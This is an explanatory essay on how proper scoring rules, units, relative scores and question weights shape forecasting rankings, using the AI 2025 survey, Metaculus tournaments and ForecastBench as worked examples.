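Here *y* is the outcome, *X* and *X*′ are two independent draws from the participant's distribution, and E means the average over draws. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome. The second adjusts for how spread out the forecast is. If a forecast puts all its probability on one value, the second term is zero and the score is the absolute error.

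The log score can also be applied to distributions, as the natural logarithm of the density (the probability per unit of the quantity) at the outcome. A density can exceed 1, so this score can be positive, unlike the log score for yes-or-no questions, which is at most 0. Switching the unit from billions to millions of dollars lowers every participant's log score on the question by 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000), so the gaps between participants stay the same.

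In a simple example, one person spreads their probability evenly from $8 billion to $40 billion, with none outside that range. Another does the same from $12 billion to $22 billion.

| Forecast for revenue | Continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) | Log score of the density (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread, 8 to 40 | 3.9 | −3.5 |
| Evenly spread, 12 to 22 | 11.7 | minus infinity |
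| All on 16 | 14.4 | minus infinity |

The log score gives the second and third forecasts the same worst possible score, because both ruled out what happened. The continuous ranked probability score accounts for how far each forecast was from the outcome, so it ranks the second higher.

The log score and the weighted interval score can also disagree about which forecast is better. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred on 60 cases of a disease with a narrower one centred on 80, when the actual number turns out to be 190. The log score slightly favours the first forecast (−9.37 against −9.69) because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score favours the second (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is better) because it was closer to 190. If the numbers were hospital beds, the second forecast would have led to better preparation, since it gave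 a 5% chance of needing more than 128 beds, compared with 118 for the first. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, even an infinite number of outcomes would not necessarily settle such disagreements.

### How units become weights

All these scores except the log score are in the units of the question, so an organiser who adds them up is adding percentage points to billions of dollars. The next table shows such a sum for the median forecasts in AI 2025. Its last two columns use the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of forecast and outcome, which measures the error as a ratio.

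| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Absolute error | Share of total | Error on log scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | under 1% | 0.03 | 1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 13% | 0.08 | 3% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% | 20.0 | 36% | 0.28 | 12% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 22% | 0.19 | 8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 1% | 0.02 | 1% |
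| Revenue ($ billion) | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 26% | 0.64 | 27% |
| Top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 1.4 | 2% | 1.16 | 48% |

RE-Bench barely affects the total of raw errors, partly because the forecasts were good but mainly because its scores are around 1. Even a very poor forecast of 0.6, no better than the best AI result when the survey began, would have added only about 0.5 to a total of 56. If the organisers had recorded revenue in millions of dollars, revenue errors would have made up 99.7% of the total, and the other six questions would have had almost no effect.

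The choice of unit can therefore decide who wins. Suppose Forecaster C answers $28 billion for revenue and 62% for Cybench, while Forecaster D answers $16 billion and 76%. In billions of dollars and percentage points, C's errors add up to 22.4 and D's to 20.4, so D wins. With revenue in millions, the totals are 2,420 for C and 14,406 for D, so C wins. The unit acts as a weight on the question, although nobody chose or announced that weight.

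Giving every question the same unit would not fully solve the problem. *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (Bolin and Wallin, 2019) shows that the continuous ranked probability score gives more weight to questions with more uncertain outcomes. In its example, one quantity has ten times the standard deviation of another. A forecaster who misjudges both by the same proportion loses ten times as much on the more uncertain one, whereas the log score penalises the two errors equally. In AI 2025, the questions about FrontierMath and the country's top problem both had percentages as answers, but the FrontierMath figure could plausibly have ended anywhere from 20% to 80%, while the top-problem figure was unlikely to leave the low single digits.

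Organisers may want some of this weighting. Bolin and Wallin mention forecasts of disease cases by county, where treating all counties equally would give each person in a small county more influence. It is harder to see why a survey of AI progress should give more weight to benchmarks whose results are uncertain by more percentage points.

One remedy is to divide each question's score by a typical error size before adding the scores. The divisor must not depend on the participant's own forecast or on the outcome. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, warn that scaling by the observed value can make a score improper. Dividing a forecaster's average score by that of a reference forecast is also improper in general, although they describe the practice as established and "largely unproblematic". The safest divisor is one the organisers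 fix before anyone answers, such as the spread of forecasts in a pilot survey.

Different divisors still imply different weights. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (Corani, Damato and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice between two forecasting models stayed the same under different scaling factors, which is somewhat reassuring. But the paper's main data set had more than 30,000 series, and choosing between two rather different models is easier than ranking several hundred people on seven questions.

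Ranking the participants on each question and averaging the ranks avoids the problem of units, but Corani and colleagues show that it can favour overconfidence. They simulated outcomes from a known bell curve and compared the correct forecast with one whose spread was 15% too small. Each forecast gave the value that the outcome should stay below 99% of the time, and they scored it on sets of four outcomes. The overconfident forecast came first in about 91% of the sets, although the correct one had the better average score. The overconfident forecast's value was slightly lower, which usually earned it a slightly better score, and it scored much worse only in the rare sets that contained an extreme outcome. With 100 outcomes per set, the correct forecast also had the better average rank. Average ranks are least reliable when each question has only one outcome, as in a survey.

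A log scale is another option, and it suits revenue well. Epoch AI found that many respondents had extrapolated from revenue doubling or tripling each year, so they were already thinking in ratios. On the raw scale, a forecast of half the true revenue has an error of 15.2 and a forecast of double has an error of 30.4. On the log scale the two errors are equal. Bosse and colleagues used a log scale to score seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe. The models' ranking on any single forecast mostly stayed the same, but their ranking by average score changed considerably, because large countries and epidemic peaks no longer dominated the averages.

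The organisers have to take the logarithm of the forecasts and outcomes before scoring them. Taking the logarithm of the scores instead is improper, and in a simulation by Bosse and colleagues it made overconfident models score best.

But as the table shows, a log scale also weights the questions unequally. The question about the country's top problem rises from 2% of the total error to 48%, because a forecast of 2% was more than three times the actual figure. Epoch AI suspects that people did not think much about the exact number and picked a round one such as 1% or 2%. On the log scale, the difference between those two is slightly larger than the median forecaster's entire error on revenue. Bosse and colleagues discuss adding a constant before taking logarithms, which also makes it possible to score forecasts of zero. Adding one percentage point to forecast and outcome would cut the error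 on this question from 1.16 to 0.61, so the choice of constant also implicitly weights the questions.

If densities are scored with the log score, the choice of scale doesn't affect the ranking, because converting a question to other units or to logarithms changes everyone's score by the same amount. But the log score requires a complete distribution, and most participants in AI 2025 gave only a median, with no range, so organisers would have to invent the rest of each person's forecast.

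## The AI 2025 survey: ranking about 400 people on eleven questions

The organisers of AI 2025 had to rank people who had given very different amounts of information. Some answered every question and added ranges, while others entered only a few medians. After the organisers filtered the data, 421 respondents remained. Of these, 380 answered the first question, about RE-Bench, and only 317 answered each of the last two, about revenue and the country's top problem. AI Futures Project gives ranks out of 413 and doesn't explain what happened to the other eight. At least 96 of the 413 must have skipped a question.

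Eli Lifland chose the survey's scoring formula, but it doesn't appear on the entry page set up by AI Digest, a project of the US charity Sage, or in the organisers' May 2025 update, Lifland's post about the results or Epoch AI's analysis. Epoch AI reports only that leaderboard scores ran from about −6 to 2, and that two groups of participants averaged close to 0 on the benchmark questions. Several kinds of score could produce these figures, which don't show how Lifland treated skipped questions, missing ranges or differences in units.

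### How a forecaster who "completely bombed" a question came third

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her work on AI forecasting, came third. In January 2026 she judged her own answers more harshly than that rank would suggest. She had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and had been somewhat too high on the top-problem question, though she thought she had done fine on OpenAI's risk levels. She wrote that she had "completely bombed" on revenue, where her forecast was about $17 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion.

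Cotra judged her answers against what happened, while her rank depended on how they compared with other people's answers, so her judgement and her rank are compatible. She thought she had done worst on the revenue question, but her error there was $13.4 billion, slightly smaller than the $14.4 billion error of the median forecast, which was $16 billion.

A relative score, which measures each forecaster against the others, makes this explicit. Suppose that organisers take the average error of the other participants and subtract the participant's own error, so that higher is better. Let *f* be the participant's forecast, *m* the average of the other forecasts and *y* the outcome. If every forecast was too low, the score is

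(*y* − *m*) − (*y* − *f*) = *f* − *m*

The outcome cancels out of the score, so with the others averaging $16 billion, Cotra would get +1 whether revenue came to $30 billion or $60 billion. In the real survey the cancellation was probably only partial, since more than half of the 80% ranges for revenue contained the outcome and some people's medians may well have been above it.

If everyone answers every question, ranking people by their total error produces the same order as ranking them by this relative score. The two rankings can differ when people skip questions. A participant who matched the median forecast on all seven quantities in the survey would have had an average error of 0.34 on the log scale. Skipping revenue would have reduced it to 0.29, and skipping the top-problem question as well would have reduced it to 0.12. Ranking by average error would therefore have rewarded this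 person for leaving out the two questions that most people got badly wrong. Their relative score, with the median forecast as the benchmark, would have been 0 in all three cases.

Cotra's result on revenue also depends on whether the formula used whole distributions. Suppose two participants' forecasts are bell curves with a standard deviation of $5 billion, the first centred on $17 billion and the second on $16 billion. Under the log score, the first participant leads by 0.56 if revenue turns out to be $30.4 billion and by 1.74 if it turns out to be $60 billion. The lead grows the further revenue exceeds both forecasts. Without Lifland's formula, we can say that a shared error probably protected Cotra's rank, but not by how much.

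Her overestimates on the benchmarks may have hurt her ranking less than her review implies, for a similar reason. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, even a forecast of 100% was closer than the median. On OSWorld, any forecast between 60% and about 85% was closer than the median. A mistake hurts a forecaster's ranking more on a question that most people got right. For example, the median forecast for RE-Bench was almost exactly right, and two members of the AI Futures Project who expected faster progress, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, did worse on it relative to other forecasters than on any other question.

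### Why so many people made the same mistake

The questionnaire probably caused part of the shared error on revenue. It gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on a report of OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. With hindsight, Epoch AI puts the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Cotra heard the $6.4 billion figure from a friend and concluded that, if it was right, her forecast had been only somewhat too low. Her forecast of $17 billion was about 3.8 times the $4.5 billion she remembered as the starting figure. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which would still have been too low because revenue grew about 4.8 times from the corrected base.

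Cybench had the same problem. Binksmith and colleagues told respondents that the best result so far was 35%, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had already measured 45% for OpenAI's model o1. When all participants start from the same outdated number, the mistake has little effect on the ranking but makes the group look worse at forecasting than it is, though anyone who looked up a newer figure had an advantage.

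Participants could also have misread the revenue question, which asked for annualized revenue, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In a fast-growing company, the annualized figure for December is much higher than the revenue for the whole year. Cotra did confuse the two, and her forecast of $17 billion was very close to total revenue for 2025. At first she thought this explained her error. Then she realised that she must have multiplied the figure in the questionnaire by a growth rate, and because that figure was already annualized, her answer was too. Lifland makes the same argument about participants in general.

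Epoch AI looked for this confusion in the 33 explanations participants wrote for their revenue forecasts. Nine explicitly referred to annualized revenue, two were clearly about the full year, and 22 were too vague to classify. This is weak evidence against a widespread misreading, because so few explanations could be classified and only about a tenth of those who answered the question wrote one.

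The evidence that participants overlooked information is somewhat better for the RE-Bench question. The background material listed an estimated ceiling for each of the seven tasks, and these average 1.82, but some participants forecast a higher score. They may have disagreed with the estimates, but Epoch AI suspects from their explanations that they hadn't considered them.

### Answering before or after o3

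OpenAI announced its model o3 about three weeks after the survey opened and a month before it closed. The highest known score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to about 24%. Of the 413 people in the ranking, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it. An invitation posted in January, *Predict 2025 AI capabilities (by Sunday)* (2025), encouraged readers to enter in the final week, when they could take the new results into account.

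The effect on FrontierMath forecasts was large, with the median rising from roughly 11% before o3 to roughly 51% afterwards, against a final value of 40.7%. These medians are inferred from Epoch AI's description of the first as around 30% below the final value and the second as around 10% too high. Epoch AI must mean percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues noted that o3's score of 24% had already exceeded the earlier median.

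If all 138 early entrants had answered 11% and all 275 later ones 51%, their errors would have been about 30 and 10 points, and the average error would have been 17. Scoring against that average would give each early entrant −13 and each later one +7, so the early entrants could have made the best possible use of what they knew and still fallen 20 points behind on this question. Scoring each entrant against their own group's average would give everyone 0.

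Lifland therefore gave separate ranks for the two groups when he reported the results of the three colleagues who had taken part and agreed to be named. By default, the leaderboard identified participants only by a random ID.

| Forecaster | Answered | Overall rank, of 413 | Rank within group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | After o3 | 10th | 8th of 275 |
| Thomas Larsen | After o3 | 16th | 14th of 275 |
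| Daniel Kokotajlo | Before o3 | 41st | 8th of 138 |

Kokotajlo was in the top 10% overall but in the top 6% of those who answered without knowing about o3. Vollmer and Larsen placed slightly worse in the separate ranking than in the overall one.

If the separate rankings use the same scores as the overall one, these ranks also show when other top entrants answered. Of the nine people ahead of Vollmer, two answered before o3 and seven after. One of the two was Cotra, who registered her forecasts on 13 December, so she came first or second among the early entrants. Only two of the top 16 and eight of the top 41 answered before o3. If the date of entry had made no difference, we would expect about five and fourteen, and the chance of finding eight or fewer early entrants in the top 41 would be roughly one in thirty.

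Knowing about o3 is the obvious explanation for this, but there are others. Late entrants may simply have been better forecasters. They could also have borrowed from Cotra, Peter Wildeford (a regular top forecaster, who came 14th) or the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had all shared their forecasts publicly. The organisers also updated the questionnaire's reference figures several weeks after it opened, so early and late entrants read different background material.

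The news about o3 could mislead as well as help. Some participants reasoned from o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, which the organisers did not count, that scores would soon approach 90%. The final result was 80.9%. Early entrants who had started from the official 55% were less likely to make this mistake. Vollmer, who entered late, did worse on SWE-bench relative to other participants than on any other question.

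Splitting the ranking at o3 makes the comparison fairer, though not completely fair. Within the group of 275, someone who answered on the last day had about a month more news than someone who answered on 21 December.

### Short and long timelines

Epoch AI also compared participants by when they expected machines to outperform humans at every task. On the five benchmark questions, those who expected this by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014 and a median of +0.023, while those who expected it later had a mean of +0.059 and a median of +0.088. A *t*-test on the difference in means gave *p* = 0.39, so if the two groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time.

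The *p*-value implies a rough 95% interval for the gap, from 0.09 in favour of the shorter timelines to 0.24 in favour of the longer ones. Epoch AI calls the differences small compared with the leaderboard's range of −6 to 2. The typical spread of individual scores is a better comparison, because a few extreme scores can stretch a range. If each group had a little under 200 people, that spread was about 0.8, and the gap between the means was about a tenth of it. On either comparison, someone's timeline would have been almost no help in predicting how well they had forecast these five benchmarks.

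The result might not hold in another year, because the test accounts for chance in who took part but not in the five outcomes, which tend to move together. People with short timelines generally gave higher benchmark forecasts, so they would probably have come out ahead if progress had been faster, and would have fallen further behind if it had been slower.

We also can't tell from the comparison whose timeline is right. Lifland remarks that, on a naive reading, the world is roughly on track for human-level AI in 2030, since forecasters were about right on benchmarks and 2030 was their median date. But the people who gave later dates did at least as well on the benchmarks, so the same reading would support their dates too. Epoch AI points out that people can have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Lifland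 and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades, disagree on this point.

In both groups the median was higher than the mean, probably because a few very low scores pulled the mean down. A participant with a benchmark score of +0.01 might take the plus sign to mean they did better than most people, but that score was below the median in both groups.

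### Outcomes that moved

Epoch AI corrected the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. The correction could also reverse the order of two participants. A forecast of 60% beats one of 75% under the original figure, with an error of 6.3 points against 8.7, but loses under the corrected figure, with an error of 12.6 against 2.4. An upward correction can only help the higher of two forecasts relative to the lower one, so this one probably helped people with short timelines. Neither Lifland nor Epoch AI specifies which figure was used to calculate the published ranks and group averages, and the gap of 0.073 between the two timeline groups is small enough that the correction might matter.

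Several other outcomes involved a judgement call. The RE-Bench question was about all seven original tasks, but the 1.13 comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of them. Epoch AI thinks newer models might have scored higher. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 on 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks, and it solved 32. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final score doesn't measure exactly what participants were forecasting.

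The answer to the top-problem question depended on which months of polling the organisers averaged. They used 0.625%, while Cotra cites 1% for December alone. With 1% as the outcome, the median forecast's error on the log scale would have been 0.69 instead of 1.16. Even if these choices were reasonable, they could have affected the ranking of several hundred people, because most of their scores were close together.

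### The 2026 edition

AI Futures Project published Lifland's announcement of the next edition on 17 January 2026, eight days before the survey closed. The questions were again all optional and covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and uplift (the extra help people get from AI). The post doesn't state the scoring formula or mention any change to it.

One new question was about the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The record in January was 4 hours 49 minutes. Participants had to forecast how many months this record takes to double, and Lifland again had the final say. The answer comes from a line fitted through the record-setting models of the preceding twelve months, so it depends on when each record was set as well as on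 the latest record.

Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on the same question, and their comments show how easily people can confuse the number of doublings in a year with the doubling time. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, one trader expected a horizon of at least 19 hours by the end of the year. He divided 19 hours by the current record, took the base-2 logarithm and got 1.98. He wondered whether this meant a doubling time of less than three months. Another trader explained that 1.98 was the number of doublings in a year, so the doubling time was about six months. We can't tell from one comment how common the mistake was among survey participants, but anyone who made it would have forecast much faster progress than the moderate pace they expected.

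Scoring the error in months rather than hours also affects how much a disagreement counts. Starting from the January record, doubling times of three and four months lead to horizons of about 77 and 39 hours after a year, while doubling times of five and six months lead to about 25 and 19 hours. An organiser who scores in months treats these two one-month disagreements as equal, although the first is a gap of 38 hours and the second a gap of 6.

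Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below 15. She writes in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March this already seemed clearly too conservative. For annualized revenue she forecast $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. She describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure, slightly less than the multiple behind her forecast the year before. A fivefold increase would have been about $150 billion, but if she entered $110 billion in a survey, the organisers would score $110 billion.

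## Metaculus and ForecastBench: relative scores and question weights

Unlike the organisers of AI 2025, Metaculus publishes the formulas behind its rankings. Each formula starts from the log score, which is never positive on a yes-or-no question. Metaculus found that people had trouble with scores that were always negative, so it converts the log score into two others that can be positive.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every outcome the same probability. If *r* is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, the formula for a yes-or-no question is

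Baseline score = 100 × (ln *r* − ln 0.5) / ln 2

An answer of 50% scores 0, and complete certainty in the right outcome would score +100. The worst possible score is −897, for giving 0.1% to something that happens. On a question with *N* options, 1/*N* replaces 0.5 and ln *N* replaces ln 2. On questions about quantities, the formula uses the density at the outcome and divides by 2. Metaculus chose that divisor because it gave these questions roughly the same average score as yes-or-no questions.

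The Peer score compares a forecast with those of the other participants:

Peer score = 100 × the average of (ln *r* − ln *s*) over all other forecasters

Here *s* is the probability that another forecaster gave to what happened. The next table applies both formulas to an invented question with three forecasters.

| Forecast | Baseline, event happens | Peer, event happens | Baseline, event does not happen | Peer, event does not happen |
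|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +93 | +11.3 | −332 | −104 |
| 90% | +85 | +3.2 | −232 | 0 |
| 80% | +68 | −14.5 | −132 | +104 |
| Sum of Peer scores | | 0 | | 0 |

If the event happens, the third forecaster's log score is −0.223 and the other two average −0.078. The difference is −0.145, which is multiplied by 100 to give a Peer score of −14.5. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero because each gap between two forecasters raises one's score and lowers the other's by the same amount. An older version of Metaculus's worked example omits the factor of 100, so its Peer scores of −2.5, 0.5 and 2 should be −250, 50 and 200.

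### What a negative Peer score means

A good forecast can still get a negative Peer score. The third forecaster gave 80% to an event that happened, for a Baseline score of +68. Their Peer score is negative only because the other two gave the event even higher probabilities.

It also doesn't show that the other two were better forecasters. If the true chance was 80%, the person who answered 80% could expect a Peer score of +9, and the person who answered 95% could expect −12. The person who answered 80% would still get a negative Peer score four times out of five. The reverse can happen when the outcome surprises everyone, and a forecaster can then get a Baseline score of −132 but a Peer score of +104.

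A small positive score can also be below the median, as it could in AI 2025. In Metaculus's records up to November 2023, the median Peer score was +2 on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and +3 on questions about quantities.

Before 2024, tournaments used the Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of all the others. Most people had negative Relative scores because the median forecast is very hard to beat. Metaculus reports that many found this "demoralizing" and that it put people off tournaments, which was one reason for creating the Peer score. This is decent evidence that participants disliked negative scores, but it doesn't show how many thought a negative score meant they were below average.

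The community forecast, Metaculus's median of all participants' forecasts with more weight on recent ones, usually has a positive Peer score. This is possible even though the crowd is being compared with itself, because only the individual participants' scores must average zero. In the example above, the median is 90%. If the event happens, the median's log score is −0.105, against an average of −0.127 for the three forecasters, so the median is about 2 points ahead after multiplying by 100. If the event doesn't happen, the median ties with the average.

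A simple average of the forecasts always scores at least zero, because the logarithm's curve bends downwards and the logarithm of an average is therefore never below the average of the logarithms. The median can score below zero. If three people answer 90%, 90% and 10%, the median scores +73 if the event happens and −73 if it doesn't. The community forecast does well over many questions because confident majorities are right more often than wrong, and because a median is less noisy than most individual forecasts.

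### Five easy questions and a prize pool

In 2024 Metaculus had to decide whether to add up Baseline or Peer scores in tournaments, and how to turn the totals into prize money. Sylvain explains the choice on Metaculus's behalf in *New Tournament Scoring*. One test was how easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, affect each score. Suppose a forecaster averages +40 on the Baseline score and +20 on the Peer score over 30 questions, for totals of 1,200 and 600. The organisers then add five questions to which everyone answers 99.9%. Each adds about 100 to the Baseline total, which rises to about 1,700, while the Peer total stays at 600.

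The extra 500 Baseline points wouldn't change the order of people who answered all five easy questions about the sunrise, since they would all get them. Anyone who skipped the questions would fall 500 points behind. The points would also change the prizes if the money were split in proportion to the square of each person's total. Two people with totals of 1,200 and 600 would split it 80 to 20 without the easy questions and about 70 to 30 with them. The easy questions change nothing under the Peer score, which Sylvain calls a strong argument for using it.

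Metaculus first considered paying prizes in proportion to total scores, but found that everyone got a very small share. It then compared squaring the total with an exponential formula, under which a fixed lead in points multiplies the prize by a fixed factor. The unadjusted exponential formula gives all the money to one person once there are enough questions, so Metaculus rescaled it as if every tournament had the same number of questions. The next table shows the average results when Metaculus applied some of these formulas to past tournaments. The last column gives the share of their prize that a good forecaster would keep after missing the first half of a tournament.

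| Prize formula | Best forecaster's share | Top ten's share | Prize kept after missing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old formula | 41% | 61% | 39% |
| Square of Baseline total | 12% | 59% | 25% |
| Square of Peer total | 21% | 73% | 25% |
| Exponential of Baseline (15 questions) | 26% | 76% | 3% |
| Exponential of Peer (30 questions) | 31% | 65% | 3% |

Metaculus ranks people by their Peer total but bases prize money on the square of that total, which makes small leads worth more. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 the two highest-placed people in Metaculus's summer tournament had 621 and 588 points, behind a bot with 661. The first person's lead of about 6% over the second would have been worth about 12% more prize money. Anyone with a negative total wins nothing.

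Squaring slightly weakens the incentive to be honest, which is why Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" only for tournaments with many independent questions. The expected value of a squared total is

(expected total)² + variance of the total

so a forecaster can gain from answers that make the total more variable, even if they lower it a little on average. Suppose someone expects +20 per question with a standard deviation of 60. Over ten independent questions, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 36,000, which makes variability worth almost as much as accuracy. Over a hundred questions, the terms are 4,000,000 and 360,000. A survey as short as AI 2025 would be a poor place for squared prizes.

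### What a skipped question costs

In a Metaculus tournament, a skipped question counts as 0, so a participant who skips gives up the score they would have got. The size of that loss depends on which score the organisers add up. The average Baseline score on the site is +13, so under a Baseline total a forecaster of average ability loses about 13 points per skipped question. Under a Peer total, an average forecaster loses nothing on average, a better one who expects +20 loses 20 points, and one who expects to do worse than the others gains by skipping. Because prizes depend on the square of the total, the percentage loss in prize money is roughly double the percentage loss in points. Someone whose total falls from 600 to 580 loses 3.3% of their points and 6.6% of their prize.

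Metaculus also has a Peer Accuracy leaderboard, which ranks people by their average Peer score. A forecaster who averages +20 over 40 questions and expects +10 on the next one would expect answering it to raise their total from 800 to 810 but lower their average to 19.8. Answering a question raises a forecaster's expected total if they expect to beat the other participants, but it raises their expected average only if they expect to beat their own average. The best forecasters therefore have the most reason to be selective. Metaculus acknowledged that this might discourage some people from answering, and considered letting users declare, before their first forecast on a question, whether it should count.

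When Metaculus first ranked users by their plain average, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the top places went to people who had answered between 30 and 40. Its original design solved this by adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone had at least 40. Someone who averages +40 over ten questions therefore ends up with an average of +10 and ranks behind someone who averages +15 over forty. This is harsh on good forecasters with little time, but ten questions are too few to distinguish skill from luck.

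### Five questions that are nearly one question

Metaculus multiplies each Peer score by a question weight before adding it to the total. The weight is normally 1, and Metaculus usually changes it when a question is highly correlated with others in the same tournament. Because the Peer score is a difference between log scores, a question's unit of measurement doesn't affect how much the question counts.

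The five benchmark results in AI 2025 tended to move together. If every question has equal weight, one correct hunch about the pace of progress can raise a participant's score on five questions, while a correct view on revenue raises it on only one. The next table gives invented Peer scores for two participants, E and F.

| | Each of five benchmark questions | Revenue | Total with equal weights | Total with benchmarks at 0.2 |
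|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | +10 | −30 | 20 | −20 |
| F | −2 | +15 | 5 | 13 |

With equal weights, E beats F 20 to 5. If each of the five benchmark questions is weighted 0.2, so that together they count as much as the revenue question, F beats E 13 to −20.

A weight of 0.2 would be right if a participant's score on one of the five questions always matched their score on the others. If the scores are only partly correlated, with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the five questions contain as much information as 5/(1 + 4*ρ) independent questions, so each should get a weight of 1/(1 + 4*ρ). A correlation of 0.5 implies a weight of one third, and F still wins. E and F tie at a weight of 0.75, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.08. Organisers have to guess the correlation, because a survey held once a year gives them very little data to estimate it from.

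Organisers may also weight questions by how much they care about a subject. In the 2022 Autocast competition for AI forecasting systems, the ranking added three scores, one each for 182 multiple-choice, 356 numerical and 826 true-or-false questions. In *Same weight for each question type?*, the participant matravox (2022) asked why the true-or-false questions didn't count for more. The organisers replied that they wanted progress on all three types and that true-or-false questions would otherwise dominate. Both positions are reasonable, but the two weightings can produce different winners.

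The order in which organisers average scores can also determine how much each question counts. A US intelligence research agency ran a four-year tournament with daily forecasts. It averaged each question's daily scores first and then averaged across questions (Merkle and Hartman, 2018, *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*). If it had averaged all the daily scores at once, a question open for 100 days would have counted twenty times as much as one open for five.

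### Why the weights have to come first

With the scores in the table above, E wins if the benchmark questions have a weight above 0.75, and F wins if they have a lower weight. An organiser who set the weights after seeing these scores would therefore be choosing the winner, and would be suspected of bias even if they had no favourite.

Weights that depend on the outcome also stop honest answers from being best. Suppose the organisers double a question's weight if the event happens, perhaps because it then seems more important. A participant who believes the event has probability *p* and reports *q* can expect a log score of

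2*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

This expected score is highest at *q* = 2*p*/(1 + *p*), not at *q* = *p*. Someone who believes 50% does best by reporting 67%, and someone who believes 20% does best by reporting 33%. The Brier score gives the same two answers. Participants who suspected that the organisers would do this would all raise their probabilities, and the survey would overstate how likely they think the event is.

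Changing a question's weight after a tournament has opened is harmless if nobody yet knows the outcome and the reason for the change is unrelated to it. Annulling a question, as the organisers of AI 2025 did with persuasion risk, is the same as setting its weight to 0. If organisers tended to annul questions when the event had not happened and keep them when it had, they would be giving Yes outcomes extra weight in the way the formula describes.

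### How ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, ranks AI systems and people on one leaderboard. Its superforecasters answered a single set of questions in July 2024, and most of the AI systems have answered only later questions. An ordinary average Brier score would therefore favor whoever got the easier questions.

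*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes ForecastBench, which opens a new round of 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction platforms, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from databases. One example is whether a measure of expected inflation will have risen a year later.

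To compare forecasters across rounds, the institute adjusts each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due, and the adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's. Lower scores are better. Suppose the price was 70% and the event didn't happen. The market's Brier score is 0.49, so a forecaster who said 60% gets 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. On another question, the price was 95% and the event happened. A forecaster who said 90% gets 0.01 − 0.0025 = +0.0075. The first forecaster has the better adjusted score, even though their raw score is much worse (0.36 against 0.01).

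Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each score is the sum of a forecaster's general level, a question's difficulty and noise, estimating all the levels and difficulties together. If system P beats Q by 0.02 on the questions they share, and Q beats R by 0.01 on a different set, the model puts P ahead of R by about 0.03, even though P and R never answered the same question. Bastani and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them relied entirely on other AI models' scores.

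Like the relative score in the AI 2025 example, the adjusted score can change the order of two forecasters only if they answered different questions. Vaticinus Research (2026) confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench data in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Within each round, every system had answered the same questions, and subtracting the market's score did not change the rankings.

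Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that, in the institute's simulations, the adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Dominus, who recalculated the leaderboard from public data, found that the adjustment slightly favors forecasters with harder questions, because the average forecaster trails the market by less on questions that are hard for the market. Correcting this would change the superforecasters' adjusted score of −0.0173 by only 0.0006.

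### The Brier Index

In March 2026 the institute began to publish its results on a new scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Answering 50% to everything gives an index of 50%, and perfect forecasts give 100%. The superforecasters' overall Brier score of 0.086 converts to an index of 70.6%, and the best AI systems' 0.103 converts to 67.9%. A forecaster who gave 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that didn't would get the same index as the superforecasters.

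Because the index is a percentage, people may read it as the share of questions a forecaster got right. Kučinskas and colleagues warn against this with the example of a forecaster who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't. That forecaster is on the right side of 50% every time but has an index of only 51%.

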